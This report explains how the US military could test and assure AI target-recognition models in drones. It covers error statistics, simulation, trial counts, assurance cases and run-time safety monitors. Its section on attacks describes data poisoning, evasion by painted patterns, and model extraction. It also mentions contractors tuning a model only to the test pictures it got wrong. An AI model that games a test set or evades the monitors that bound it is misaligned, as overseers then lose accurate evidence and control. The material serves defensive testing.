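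Developmental testers help the programme decide whether to train the model on the existing pictures or gather more. They check that the data are clean, are correctly labelled and cover what the crew will encounter, and they assess which other missions the data would suit. DoD's rules on models and data require such checks, but as of February 2025 no official guidance explained how to do them.

### Testing the model alone

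Developers and developmental testers next run the trained model on pictures it has not seen. In the earlier example, the model found 90 of 100 tanks and wrongly labelled 30 of 900 other vehicles as tanks.

Tanks are likely to be rarer on the roads where the drone will fly. Suppose that only one vehicle in a hundred is a tank, and that the model makes each kind of mistake at the same rate as before. A table of its right and wrong answers, which engineers call a confusion matrix, would look like this for 10,000 vehicles:

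| | Model says "tank" | Model says "something else" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other vehicle | 330 | 9,570 | 9,900 |

The model's accuracy is (90 + 9,570) ÷ 10,000, or 96.6%, slightly higher than before. Its recall is still 90%, but its precision has fallen from 75% to about 21% (90 ÷ 420), so nearly four out of five boxes on the crew's screen are around something other than a tank. A program that never identified anything as a tank would be useless, yet its accuracy on the same roads would be 99%. The Department of Defense makes the same point with the example of a model that always predicts no terrorist attack is imminent.

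Developers can trade one kind of error for the other. The model gives each possible tank a score, and the drone displays a box only if the score passes a threshold. Suppose a higher threshold reduces the false boxes from 330 to 30 but also reduces the tanks found from 90 to 70. Precision and recall are then both 70%. A crew with time to check every box might prefer the lower threshold, because it misses fewer tanks. A missile that attacks without human approval needs far fewer false detections than either threshold produces.

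Some developers combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score, which treats them as equally important. A model with 90% precision and 60% recall has the same F1 score as one with the figures reversed, although the first misses more tanks and the second more often marks trucks as tanks. Testers therefore need to ask crews which error is worse and check that the developers trained the model with that preference, because training improves only what its scoring formula rewards. It also matters what the model mistakes for a tank, because mistaking a school bus for one is a much worse error than mistaking an enemy's armoured carrier for one.

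The crew may also see the model's confidence in each label. That confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the labels with 90% confidence are right. Testers can check this by grouping the labels by confidence and counting the correct ones in each group. CDAO's *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022) lists calibration among the things its testing resources cover.

Calibration can also fail when targets become rarer. Suppose 90% confidence was right for a set in which one vehicle in ten was a tank. The odds of a tank were 1 to 9 before the model processed the picture and 9 to 1 afterwards, so the picture multiplied the odds by 81. On roads where one vehicle in a hundred is a tank, the odds start at 1 to 99. Multiplying by 81 gives 81 to 99, or a probability of 45%, but the screen still shows 90% unless engineers adjust the model for the new setting.

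Testers then alter the pictures to see how easily the model fails. JATIC includes a toolkit that makes realistic changes to images, and another that produces saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the output. If the map for a picture of a tank highlights the sand around it, a correct label is poor evidence that the model recognises tanks. In metamorphic testing, testers change the input in a known way and check how the output changes. A mirrored picture of a tank still shows a tank, so the model's label should stay the same, and nobody needs to label the new picture by hand.

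The programme uses these results to decide whether to install the model, retrain it or change its threshold. Manual 5000.101 requires operational testers to test the model inside the weapon and allows them to test it by itself as well. That priority is reasonable because crews never use the model by itself, but programmes that skip tests of the model alone will find it harder to explain a failure in the air.

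### Installing the model in the drone

The contractor trained its model on powerful computers, but the drone has only a small one. To run the model on the drone, engineers may have to compress it or convert it to another format, and either step can change its answers. Operational testers must consider these effects, so they can't rely only on the original model's score.

CDAO advises programmes to start with a stable system and a model that has passed its own tests, then to connect the parts gradually and test after each step. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) names five things to evaluate: functionality, reliability, security, compatibility and interoperability. For the drone, that means finding out whether:

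- the model still finds tanks when it gets its pictures from the drone's camera;
- it keeps working for a whole mission;
- an intruder could reach it through a weaker component;
- it runs properly on the drone's hardware and operating system;
- other components interpret its output correctly.

Testers can easily overlook processing delays. If the drone takes half a second to process a picture, a tank moving at 40 kilometres an hour has travelled more than five metres before its box appears. The drone may also have a second model that follows a marked vehicle from one picture to the next. If the first model mistakes a truck for a tank in one picture, the second may keep tracking the truck, so the error continues. Testers would not find this problem by testing either model alone. The contractor's engineers and the developmental testers use what they find to decide whether to retrain a model,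 redesign a connection or proceed to flight.

### Checking the simulator against live flights

Testers can't fly the drone in every combination of weather, terrain, camouflage and enemy action. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises DoD, recommended exploring thousands of cases in simulation, then running selected difficult ones in the real world to see whether the results match. DoD quotes this advice in its February guidebook.

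The most faithful simulator runs the drone's actual software at full speed and supplies it with realistic camera images. Tests on a simplified copy of the software could miss important failures. The government therefore needs the right to use the contractor's code. It also needs people who can update the simulator as the code changes.

To check the simulator, testers can record its predictions for a set of flights, then fly them and compare the results. Suppose the simulator predicts that the model will find 88% of tanks through haze from 2,000 metres, but the model finds 61% in the real flights. The simulated haze may be too thin, or the real camera may vibrate in a way that the simulator leaves out. After correcting the simulator, the testers need new flights to check it again, because the old ones would only show that they had fitted it to results they already knew.

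DoD accredits a simulator for a particular use, so approval for simulating summer desert shouldn't carry over to snowy woodland. Even within the approved use, agreement with live data at a few points may not be enough, because a learned model can fail between them. DoD concedes that its methods cannot validate a simulator where there is no live data and behaviour may change abruptly. Simulation is most useful for finding possible failures, which testers can then look for in flight tests. A long run of simulated successes is weaker evidence, because none of them tests the model against features the simulator lacks.

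### Developmental flights

Air Force developmental testing focuses on safe flight and on whether a system meets its technical specifications, according to the National Academies. For the drone, test crews and engineers would count the tanks the model finds and misses during flights, and interrupt the data link to see whether the drone responds as its designers intended.

DoD's September guidebook recommends several ways to get more from each flight. Programmes can first install the software on a surrogate, a different aircraft that is cheaper or safer to fly. They can also use "cognitive instrumentation" to record the software's internal steps as it runs. If the drone ignores a tank, the recording could show whether the model missed it or another program discarded the detection. Testers can also combine a real drone with simulated enemies, or with people in flight simulators, to test it in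 a crowded battle without the cost and danger of staging one.

The September guidebook also notes that autonomy moves some safety responsibility from the user to the designer, developer and tester. A pilot in the cockpit can respond to a surprising situation, but for an uncrewed aircraft, someone must have anticipated the situation or at least given the aircraft a safe response.

For the largest programmes on DoD's oversight list, the under secretary for research and engineering approves the strategy for developmental testing. The military department then holds a readiness review and decides whether the drone can enter operational trials. If the drone fails at this stage, it goes back to the engineers, and Instruction 5000.98 tells programmes to plan time to make repairs and test them. The number of flights needed to justify moving on is a separate statistical question.

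### Operational trials with real users

Instruction 5000.98 requires operational testers to test a drone that represents the ones the Air Force will field, with trained operators and across the relevant range of weather and threats. CDAO warns against using engineers, contractors or "golden" crews to judge the training, because an exceptional crew can compensate for a poor system.

Good results from the model don't guarantee good results from the crew and model together. Suppose the model again finds 90 of the 100 tanks, but puts 330 boxes around other vehicles. After an hour of dismissing false boxes, the crew also dismisses a third of the correct ones, leaving only 60 tanks found. A hurried crew may also make the more dangerous mistake of accepting a box around a bus. Testers have to measure both errors under a realistic workload.

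Under Manual 5000.101, testers must assess whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves the conditions in which it performs well. They must also assess whether users can notice unexpected behaviour and respond in time. Some of these qualities are hard to measure. CDAO found no ready-made measures of how a system's explanations affect its users, or of emergent behaviour.

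Testers don't have to repeat every developmental flight. Instruction 5000.98 lets them count earlier data after a formal review of its suitability, but tells them to reconsider data that later hardware or software changes may have affected. This seriously limits the reuse of earlier data for a learned model, because the contractor may have retrained the model since the developmental flights.

The final report covers whether the drone is effective at its mission, whether it is suitable for ordinary units to operate and maintain, and how survivable and lethal it is. These findings inform the official who decides whether to buy the drone in quantity and send it to units, but unfavorable findings don't automatically stop a purchase.

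### Live fire tests and attacks on the model

Live fire testers may shoot at the drone's structure or fire its missile at a real tank. Manual 5000.101 also requires testing the model against poisoning, evasion, interrogation and extraction. An enemy poisons a model by corrupting its data, for instance by adding mislabelled pictures to the training set. Evasion happens while the model is in use, for instance when the enemy paints a pattern on a tank that makes the model classify it as a truck. In interrogation, the enemy queries the model repeatedly to learn how it responds, and in extraction, the enemy retrieves information from it.

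Live fire organisations can measure how far the model's recall falls under each attack, and whether the crew notices. These results belong in the findings on survivability and lethality, because a missile that can destroy any tank is of little use if a cheap painted pattern hides the tank from the model. Officials deciding on full production need to know about that weakness as much as they need to know about the warhead.

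### Monitoring and retesting after updates

Under Manual 5000.101, the programme manager must plan for the drone's maintenance after fielding and set criteria for new operational or live fire tests. Test organisations support monitoring that can raise an alert, switch the system off or return it to an earlier version.

Detecting a problem is harder in war than in the laboratory, because nobody labels each new picture with the correct answer. Monitoring software therefore usually compares recent pictures with the original data. It can easily detect a change from desert to snow and warn the programme that performance may have changed, but it doesn't measure the new error rate. It can also miss a change in what the pictures mean. If the enemy starts carrying missile launchers in ordinary trucks, the trucks look the same but the right response to them is different.

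DoD notes that the drone may need equipment to record the model's inputs and outputs even though no single mission requires it. The programme has to decide on that equipment during design, when its weight and cost are more obvious than its benefits.

Suppose the model does badly in snow, and the contractor adds 5,000 winter pictures and retrains it. Testers run the old tests again as well as new ones for snow. They might find that recall rises from 55% to 85% in snow but falls from 90% to 82% in the desert. The Air Force could use the update only in winter, keep the old version or ask the contractor to try again. Any of these could be sensible, but the Air Force would not know it had this choice to make if it saw only a single average over all the pictures.

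Retraining on the same pictures can also produce a different model, because training often involves chance. A contractor therefore can't show that an update is safe just by showing that little of the data changed. Automated tests can rerun thousands of pictures cheaply, but trials with crews cost much more. Under Manual 5000.101, the extent of those trials depends on an assessment of risk.

The independent test set needs maintenance too. If testers tell the contractor which pictures the model got wrong, the contractor can fix those errors without improving the model much on other pictures. Manual 5000.101 calls for the set to grow over time, and some of the new pictures should come from recent operations. The testers should keep enough of the new pictures secret to judge the next update.

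### What a closed model prevents testers from learning

Manual 5000.101 requires the programme manager to give test organisations access to the training data, its documentation and the model's technical specifications. It also tells testers to help shape contracts so that they can obtain the trained parameters and training methods. A vendor may resist because these are trade secrets, and the government may end up owning a drone without the right to examine its model.

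Testers who have only the complete drone can still fly it and record its errors. But they might see only a few hundred tanks in a test campaign, while a test of the model alone could use tens of thousands, so they probably won't see rare failures. If the drone misses a tank, they may not be able to tell whether the camera, the model or the display was at fault. They also can't be confident about conditions they didn't fly in, because they can't examine how the model behaves there. The Department of Defense advises testers in this position to search for the typical failures of learned models, such as sensitivity to small changes, and to make more use of simulation.

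If the vendor lets testers submit pictures and see the model's answers, they can measure its precision, recall and robustness directly. They still need the training data to check whether the model was trained on any of their test pictures. If the vendor trained the model on the same public collection that the testers drew from, a score of 95% may partly reflect memorization. With access to the parameters, testers can also prove some properties of the model mathematically and search more efficiently for inputs that fool it.

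Testers should at least insist on being able to identify the version they tested. If the vendor can change the model without telling the testers, their report may describe a model that the drone no longer uses. The programme needs to secure this access before it signs the contract, while it can still choose another supplier. Once it has built the drone around one company's model, it will have much less power to demand the data. Testers can't use statistics to make up for data that the contract doesn't let them see.

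## How much testing is enough?

Testers estimate a model's failure rate by running trials, counting the failures and working out which rates are still plausible. This simple calculation gives a usable answer to how much testing is enough for a device that stays the same and works in steady conditions, but it gives only a minimum for a learned model in a weapon.

### How many trials without a failure

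In each trial, the drone passes over one bus, and the trial is a failure if the recognition model labels the bus as a tank. If the model fails on a share p of buses, it gets one bus right with probability 1 − p and n buses in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that fails on 1% of buses has a 37% chance of getting through 100 trials without a failure, so 100 trials without a failure are weak evidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

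To claim with confidence C that the failure rate is below p, testers need a run so long that a model with a failure rate of p would complete it cleanly no more than 1 − C of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

They take logarithms of both sides and divide by ln(1 − p). That number is negative, so the inequality turns round:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, testers need 299 trials without a failure (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, rounded up). For a failure rate below 0.1%, they need 2,995. At 95% confidence, the number of trials needed is about 3/p, where p is the upper limit on the failure rate.

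| Failure rate to rule out | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more trials, but showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many.

The 95% figure means that a model with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this model is good enough, which also depends on what testers knew about the model beforehand.

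All these figures assume that the model never fails during the test. For the 1% standard, testers need 473 trials if they decide in advance to allow one failure, and 628 if they allow two. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) likewise found that each additional failure significantly lengthens the necessary testing. A model that meets the requirement can also fail the test by bad luck. One with a failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. To pass reliably, a programme needs either a model much better than the requirement or a longer test that allows a few failures.

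Testers cannot get the value of p from statistics. The National Academies committee wrote that the amount of testing needed depends as much on the users as on the developers and testers, and that users will compare the new system with how the old one performed without AI. The harm a failure does also matters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) measures risk roughly as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. By that measure, a missile that mistakes one bus in 1,000 for a tank could be a greater risk than a planning aid that makes the same mistake ten times as often, if an analyst checks the aid's output.

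### What the calculation assumes

The formula requires the trials to be independent. If testers fly over the same ten buses 30 times each, they have 300 results, but the model's answer may depend almost entirely on which bus it sees. In that case they effectively have ten trials, and ten trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 26%. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes independence as an approximation at best, because one decision by a vehicle's software often affects the next. A model that keeps learning in service violates the assumption outright, since each bus it sees changes how it responds to later ones.

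Salako and Zhao found that when testers allow for such links between trials, a record with no failures can give less confidence than a record with some. A plausible reason is that testers would also see an unbroken run of successes if every trial merely repeated the one before.

Testers must also match the trials to the conditions in which crews will use the drone, including how often each condition occurs. But an enemy who learns which rare conditions make the model fail can create them on purpose, and a failure that turned up in 0.1% of random trials may then happen on most flights.

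Finally, the system has to stay the same. Pan and colleagues treat retraining as a repair and call for retesting whatever it affects. In the strictest reading, every update resets the count of clean trials to zero. A contractor that updates its model monthly would then need 2,995 new clean trials each month to keep claiming a failure rate below 0.1%.

Poor records can make the calculation unreliable even when all three assumptions hold. Salako and Muhammad studied logs that show when a classifier failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed something real. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously. For the drone, a log of 12 errors is of little use if it doesn't show how many were buses labelled as tanks.

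### How conditions multiply

The passes over buses could vary in terrain (desert, woodland or town), weather (clear, haze or snow), height (low, medium or high) and light (morning, noon or dusk). Four conditions with three levels each give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. To meet the 1% standard in every combination, testers need 81 × 299 = 24,219 passes without a failure. At ten passes a day, that would take more than six years.

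A fifth condition, such as camera angle, triples the total to 72,657. Real lists of conditions are much longer. The Department of Defense mentions temperature, wind, vegetation, wildlife, bystanders, radio traffic and the actions of allies and enemies, among others, and estimates that an autonomous system could easily face "billions to trillions of combinations". Twenty conditions at three levels each give about 3.5 billion combinations.

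Even after 24,219 trials, about four of the 81 combinations would pass by chance if the true failure rate were exactly 1% in each. By a cautious calculation, 95% confidence in all 81 at once requires 736 trials per combination, or 59,616 in total.

Testers could instead run 299 trials drawn at random from the expected mix of flights. This would support a claim about the average flight, but a combination of conditions that makes up 0.5% of flights could fail every time without breaking the 1% standard. An official may not want to accept the average if that combination is a town at dusk in the snow, with buses carrying civilians.

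### What shortcuts save, and what they assume

DoD regulations require programmes to use scientific methods of test design, and designed experiments are the oldest such way to reduce testing. A statistician can pick nine of the 81 combinations so that any two levels of different conditions, such as snow and woodland, occur together exactly once. At 299 trials per combination, this reduces the total from 24,219 trials to 2,691. But testing nine combinations can show the effect of each condition only if the effects add up, so that haze does as much harm from low height as from high. A learned model might fail only when snow, low height and dusk coincide, and the nine combinations may not include that case.

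Sequential tests save trials by letting testers stop early. If the model fails on 10% of buses, the first failure will come after about ten trials on average, and testers who require a perfect run can send the model back without flying the other 289. This mostly saves trials on bad models, since a good one still has to complete the run. Testers have to set the stopping rule in advance. If they restart the count after each failure without changing the model, a poor model will pass eventually.

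The Department of Defense also recommends Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with what people knew beforehand. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield et al., 2021) notes that if assessors already have fairly high confidence in a driverless car, this approach could reduce the distance it must drive without failure to a feasible level. The reduction is only as justified as the earlier confidence, and for a new kind of weapon with no service record, much of that confidence might come from the contractor.

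DoD describes programs that search adaptively, using earlier results to guide each new test. They look for unusual results and for conditions where a model's behaviour changes abruptly, and testers can then run flight tests under those conditions. If a fault affected 0.1% of ordinary flights, a thousand random trials would miss it 37% of the time. A search that made the fault ten times as likely to appear in each trial would almost certainly find it in as many trials. But a search that concentrates on the wrong conditions can do worse than random testing.

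In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) showed that neither random driving nor chosen scenarios are always the better way to test driverless cars. They also warned against judging safety by the number of faults found. In a study of large IBM systems, more than 60% of the faults were so rare that each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many such faults may improve safety less than fixing one common fault.

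Search results do not give a failure rate either, because testers chose the cases for their difficulty. Even if the tests cover every type of scenario, testers need the failure rate for each type and its share of real use to calculate an overall rate. Suppose the model fails on 0.5% of buses in desert, 2% in woodland and 10% in snow. If 80% of flights are over desert, 15% over woodland and 5% over snow, the overall rate is 0.4% + 0.3% + 0.5%, or 1.2%. If the fighting moves north and half the flights are over snow, with 30% over desert and 20% over woodland, the same model's overall failure rate rises to about 5.6%.

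Simulation allows far more trials than real-world testing, and DoD describes running trillions of scenarios faster than real time. This assumes that the simulator fails where the real system would. More runs reduce the random error in the simulated failure rate but not the simulator's bias. In an invented example by Zhao and colleagues, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, or 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or about 2.3%. Doubling the simulated runs does not bring the two rates close enough to meet the standard Zhao and colleagues set, and only a better simulator does. The comparison is also much weaker for rare failures, because a few hundred real trials will usually contain none.

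Analysis on paper can find some problems before any trial. The Department of Defense describes a 2023 case in which experts studied an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after it had passed the required safety reviews but before its test flights. They traced how wrong, late or missing commands could lead to danger and found 50 more safety-critical issues, including unclear handovers between person and machine. The team made 49 changes to the flight test procedures. This kind of analysis needs no statistical assumptions, but it produces no failure rate and its quality depends heavily on who does it.

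### The missile detector of 2021

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental target-recognition program that had done well under ideal conditions, with one sensor's oblique views of a single surface-to-surface missile. When the program had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor, which viewed them from almost directly above, Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021).

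The 90% in the headline was the confidence that the program assigned to its own answers, not a test score or an estimate by Air Force officials. About three in four of those answers were wrong. Simpson considered this overconfidence more worrying than the low accuracy, and blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. An operator who saw only the displayed confidence would have had no reason to doubt the answers.

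The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result cannot show which change caused the poor performance. Defense One also did not report the number of trials. The experiment is five years old and a poor measure of today's models, but it still illustrates the statistical point, because 2,995 trials without a failure at the oblique angle would have given no warning of what happened from above. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, told the outlet that this brittleness arises when developers have too much data from one vantage point and too little from others. Developers of driverless cars can film more streets, but the Air Force cannot easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every side.

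### Reusing evidence in new conditions

Discarding all the old evidence whenever conditions change would be wasteful. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much an old record should count, using the example of a driverless car that has driven through the winter and will now drive in summer. The assessor in the example starts out 80% sure that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000 in each season, and 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The method then uses the least favourable set of beliefs that fits those two statements.

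On these figures, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure could replace only about 120 summer ones. When added to 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the winter results raised confidence from 84% to about 90% that the failure rate was at most one in 1,000. Further winter driving would have raised it by less and less.

The result depends on the assessor's 90% confidence that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones. Weather records can justify that confidence for a car in summer, but it is much harder to justify for a weapon, because the enemy is trying to make the conditions worse. The calculation also covers only changes in the surroundings, and the paper leaves changes to the software for later work. An Air Force tester who wanted to carry results from one model version to the next would need a further argument that retraining had done no harm.

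### Testing against an enemy

In adversarial testing, people deliberately try to make a system fail. The Department of Defense recommends doing this repeatedly and systematically to find weaknesses, both in simulation and against the real system. It also recommends that red teams, which play the enemy, keep trying to cause failures after the system is fielded. Its reasons are that complete testing beforehand is often impossible and that many of the failures with the worst consequences are very rare.

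Unlike random trials, red-teaming can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how to sample from the ideas an enemy might have. If a red team makes the model fail, the important facts are how much time, knowledge and access it needed, and whether an enemy could have the same. If it finds nothing in two weeks, a different team, or the same team with more time, might still find a failure. DoD acknowledges that testers' assumptions about the enemy may not match real threats.

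Adversarial tests are still the best available evidence of how a model will perform under attack, and random trials cannot replace them. A programme can learn more from these tests by hiring several teams with different skills, telling some teams more about the model than others, and recording what each team tried.

### Combining the evidence in an assurance case

Methods that cover many conditions, such as simulation, rely on simplifying assumptions, while more realistic methods, such as operational trials, cover few conditions. DoD therefore advises testers that no single method can produce enough evidence about an autonomous system. It recommends that they combine the results of different methods in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it.

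In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) proposed a way for DoD to do this. The team came from the Chief Digital and AI Office, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. They wanted to combine reviews that different offices now do separately. A cyber team might check a robot's ordinary software, a safety board might check its mechanical parts, and both might approve the robot even though a doctored sensor input could make it move dangerously.

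Under the proposal, the top claim in every case is that, within its defined scope, the system will do what its users intend without unacceptable risk throughout its life. The developers break this into smaller claims, decide what evidence each one needs and specify who will review the case. They test, make improvements and test again until the reviewers accept the argument. Acceptance is conditional on the developers monitoring the system after fielding, and they reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and when unexpected risks appear.

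In a small invented case for the drone, the main claim is that, in daylight and without snow, trained crews can use the model to find tanks without an unacceptable risk of attacking a bus.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What the evidence assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The model labels fewer than one bus in 1,000 as a tank | 2,995 withheld pictures, each of a different bus, with no such label | The buses look like those in the area of operations |
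| Crews reject more than 99% of wrong boxes | 299 wrong boxes in operational trials, all rejected | Crews in war have as much time as crews in the trials |
| The drone warns the crew when conditions leave the tested range | Warnings on every test flight into snow or smoke | Dangerous changes are visible in the pictures |
| An enemy cannot easily make the model mark a bus | Two red teams tried for a month and failed | The enemy has no better knowledge or tools |

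A reviewer finds that all 2,995 buses were North American, but many people in the area of operations travel in the backs of covered trucks. The first assumption does not hold there, so the first sub-claim has no support, even though the model passed every test. The programme could collect pictures of the local vehicles and test again, restrict the drone to areas where the assumption holds, or ask an official to accept the risk knowingly. Readers would not have known about this choice if the report had given only "failure rate below 0.1%".

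Multiplying one in 1,000 by one in 100 to conclude that a bus is in danger once in 100,000 encounters is valid only if the crew's mistakes are independent of the model's. They may not be, since a covered truck that fools the model may well fool a tired crew too. Pan and colleagues give the same warning about multiplying reliabilities in systems made of several AI agents. To support the combined figure, testers would have to test real crews on the vehicles that the model misidentifies most often.

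### Confirmation bias and the search for defeaters

One objection to assurance cases is that they invite confirmation bias. A team that begins by writing "the drone is acceptably safe" will look for evidence that it is. It can describe a bad result as outside the defined scope, or stop testing once it has evidence for every box in the diagram. The proposal by Kapusta and colleagues leaves some room for this because it requires no particular level of performance or risk and lets developers set the criteria by which others will judge the system. A polished argument may then persuade an official who would have asked harder questions about raw test results.

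Defenders can reply that a good case must include the arguments against it. The Department of Defense tells programmes to identify, document and answer "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false. "The buses in the pictures do not look like local ones" is a defeater for the first sub-claim in the table. Assurance 2.0, an approach that Salako and Muhammad summarise, also requires explicit treatment of defeaters and uses probabilities to express how strong the evidence is.

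This reply is only partly convincing, because people who want a claim to be true tend to think of defeaters they can answer. It becomes much stronger if the government's independent testers write the defeaters and have access to the data and the authority to order new trials. The programme could also record, before each test, which result would make it withdraw the claim. Abandoning assurance cases would not eliminate bias, since DoD officials would still have to combine the same evidence in their heads, where nobody could check their reasoning.

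DoD concedes that overall confidence in an assurance case is hard to calculate. The 95% figure for one sub-claim does not measure whether the list of sub-claims is complete, so the official who accepts the case must judge completeness without a number.

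## How can an aircraft stay safe if its AI model errs?

Even a learned model that does well in tests may still fail in flight, because testing and verification cannot anticipate every condition it will meet. Engineers can limit the harm by letting the model fly the aircraft only while a simpler program could still recover it. This safeguard is called run-time assurance because it works during flight. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it as a complement to testing and verification.

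### The Simplex design

The best-known form of run-time assurance is the Simplex design. Engineers first proposed it for trying out new controllers on safety-critical machinery, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It has four parts: an unverified primary controller, a monitor, a verified backup controller, and a rule for switching between the controllers.

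Suppose a learned model is the primary controller of an uncrewed jet. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, set out a version that would repeat these steps throughout the flight:

1. The model proposes a command, such as a steeper dive.
2. The monitor predicts the jet's state a moment later if it follows that command.
3. The monitor simulates the backup taking over from that state, and checks that the jet would stay within its safety limits.
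4. If it would, the command goes through unchanged. If not, the backup takes control.
5. The switching rule returns control to the model, either as soon as the danger has passed or when the jet meets a separate release condition.

A good backup for a jet's AI model may be a single manoeuvre that engineers understand thoroughly. The backup should not be a second copy of the model. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that copies share design faults, so both could fail in the same situation.

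### What engineers must prove

The safety argument starts from a state in which the backup can keep the jet safe. The monitor approves only commands that lead to another such state, and if it rejects a command, the backup is still able to recover. The jet therefore never enters a state from which the backup cannot save it. To make this argument sound, engineers must show that:

- the monitor never approves a command that would leave the backup unable to recover;
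- the backup keeps the jet within its limits from every state that the monitor approves;
- the switch hands over control in time;
- the sensors and the mathematical model of the jet are accurate enough for these claims to hold in the air.

The safety proof doesn't depend on how the learned model chooses its commands, so the contractor can retrain the model without repeating the proof. A statistical claim about the model's failure rate, by contrast, may need thousands of new trials after retraining. But the proof covers only the chosen limits, and a jet that never hits the ground may still fly its mission badly. Hobbs, who worked on safe autonomy at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), and her colleagues also warned that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

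*Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) explains that many methods for designing a suitable backup become unmanageable as the number of variables grows. One alternative is to let an unproven program propose recovery paths and have a verified monitor check each path before accepting it. If the program fails to find a new path, the aircraft follows the last path the monitor accepted.

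The standards organisation ASTM International has turned the approach into an aviation standard. Its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) offers run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, in which developers provide the evidence before flight. The standard lets designers use a component whose source code is unavailable, such as a model that a vendor will not open to testers. The safeguard itself must meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires. One of the standard's worked examples is a machine-learning autopilot.

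### The mathematics of a safe state

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that break no limit from safe states, in which the vehicle can also avoid breaking a limit later. In their example, a car is two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but it cannot stop in time, so its state is unsafe.

Engineers write the vehicle's state as a list of numbers, x, which might include its height, speed and dive angle. They then look for a function h(x) that is zero or more in safe states and negative elsewhere. The larger h is, the more margin the vehicle has. To keep h from becoming negative, they require every command to satisfy

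dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number the engineers choose. The margin may shrink quickly when it is large, but it must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, and at h = 0 it must not shrink at all. If the margin starts at h₀, after t seconds it is at least h₀e^(−αt), which never falls below zero.

A control barrier function makes this possible. Engineers must also prove that in every safe state the vehicle has at least one available command that meets the function's condition. A rule that requires a 12 g turn, for example, would not protect an aircraft that can only pull 9 g.

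Simplex switches fully to the backup at the last moment, but a barrier function allows a gentler correction. The safeguard searches for the command that satisfies the barrier function's condition and differs least from the model's command, so it changes nothing when the aircraft is far from danger.

### A dive towards an altitude floor

Suppose the jet is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, and must not go below a certain altitude. Its backup is a 5 g pull-up, which means that the wings produce five times as much lift as in level flight. About 1 g of that offsets gravity and the other 4 g bends the flight path upwards. If the speed stays constant, the path is an arc of a circle with radius

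r = v² / 4g = 200² / (4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,020 m

Before it levels out, the jet loses

r(1 − cos 30°) ≈ 1,020 × 0.134 ≈ 137 m

If one second passes before the pull-up begins, the jet descends another 200 × sin 30° = 100 metres. The monitor must therefore act at least 237 metres above the floor.

At 250 metres per second, the same calculation gives about 338 metres, so a monitor that used the 237-metre threshold at every speed would act about 100 metres too late. A real monitor also has to allow for rising ground and for the time a banked aircraft needs to roll level.

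For the barrier method, let h be the jet's height above the floor minus the height that a full pull-up would cost. With α set to 0.5 per second and no delay, the rule gives these results for a jet in a 30-degree dive, which uses up 100 metres of margin per second if nobody corrects it:

| Height above floor | Margin h | Fastest permitted loss of margin | Pull-up required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 437 m | 300 m | 150 m/s | None |
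| 337 m | 200 m | 100 m/s | None |
| 237 m | 100 m | 50 m/s | About 3 g |
| 137 m | 0 m | 0 m/s | 5 g |

With a smaller α, the correction would begin higher up and be gentler, but the model would have less room to manoeuvre.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The Air Force already relies on run-time assurance in its fighters. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the predicted path comes within a safety buffer of the ground, the system takes over. On the F-16, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the terrain.

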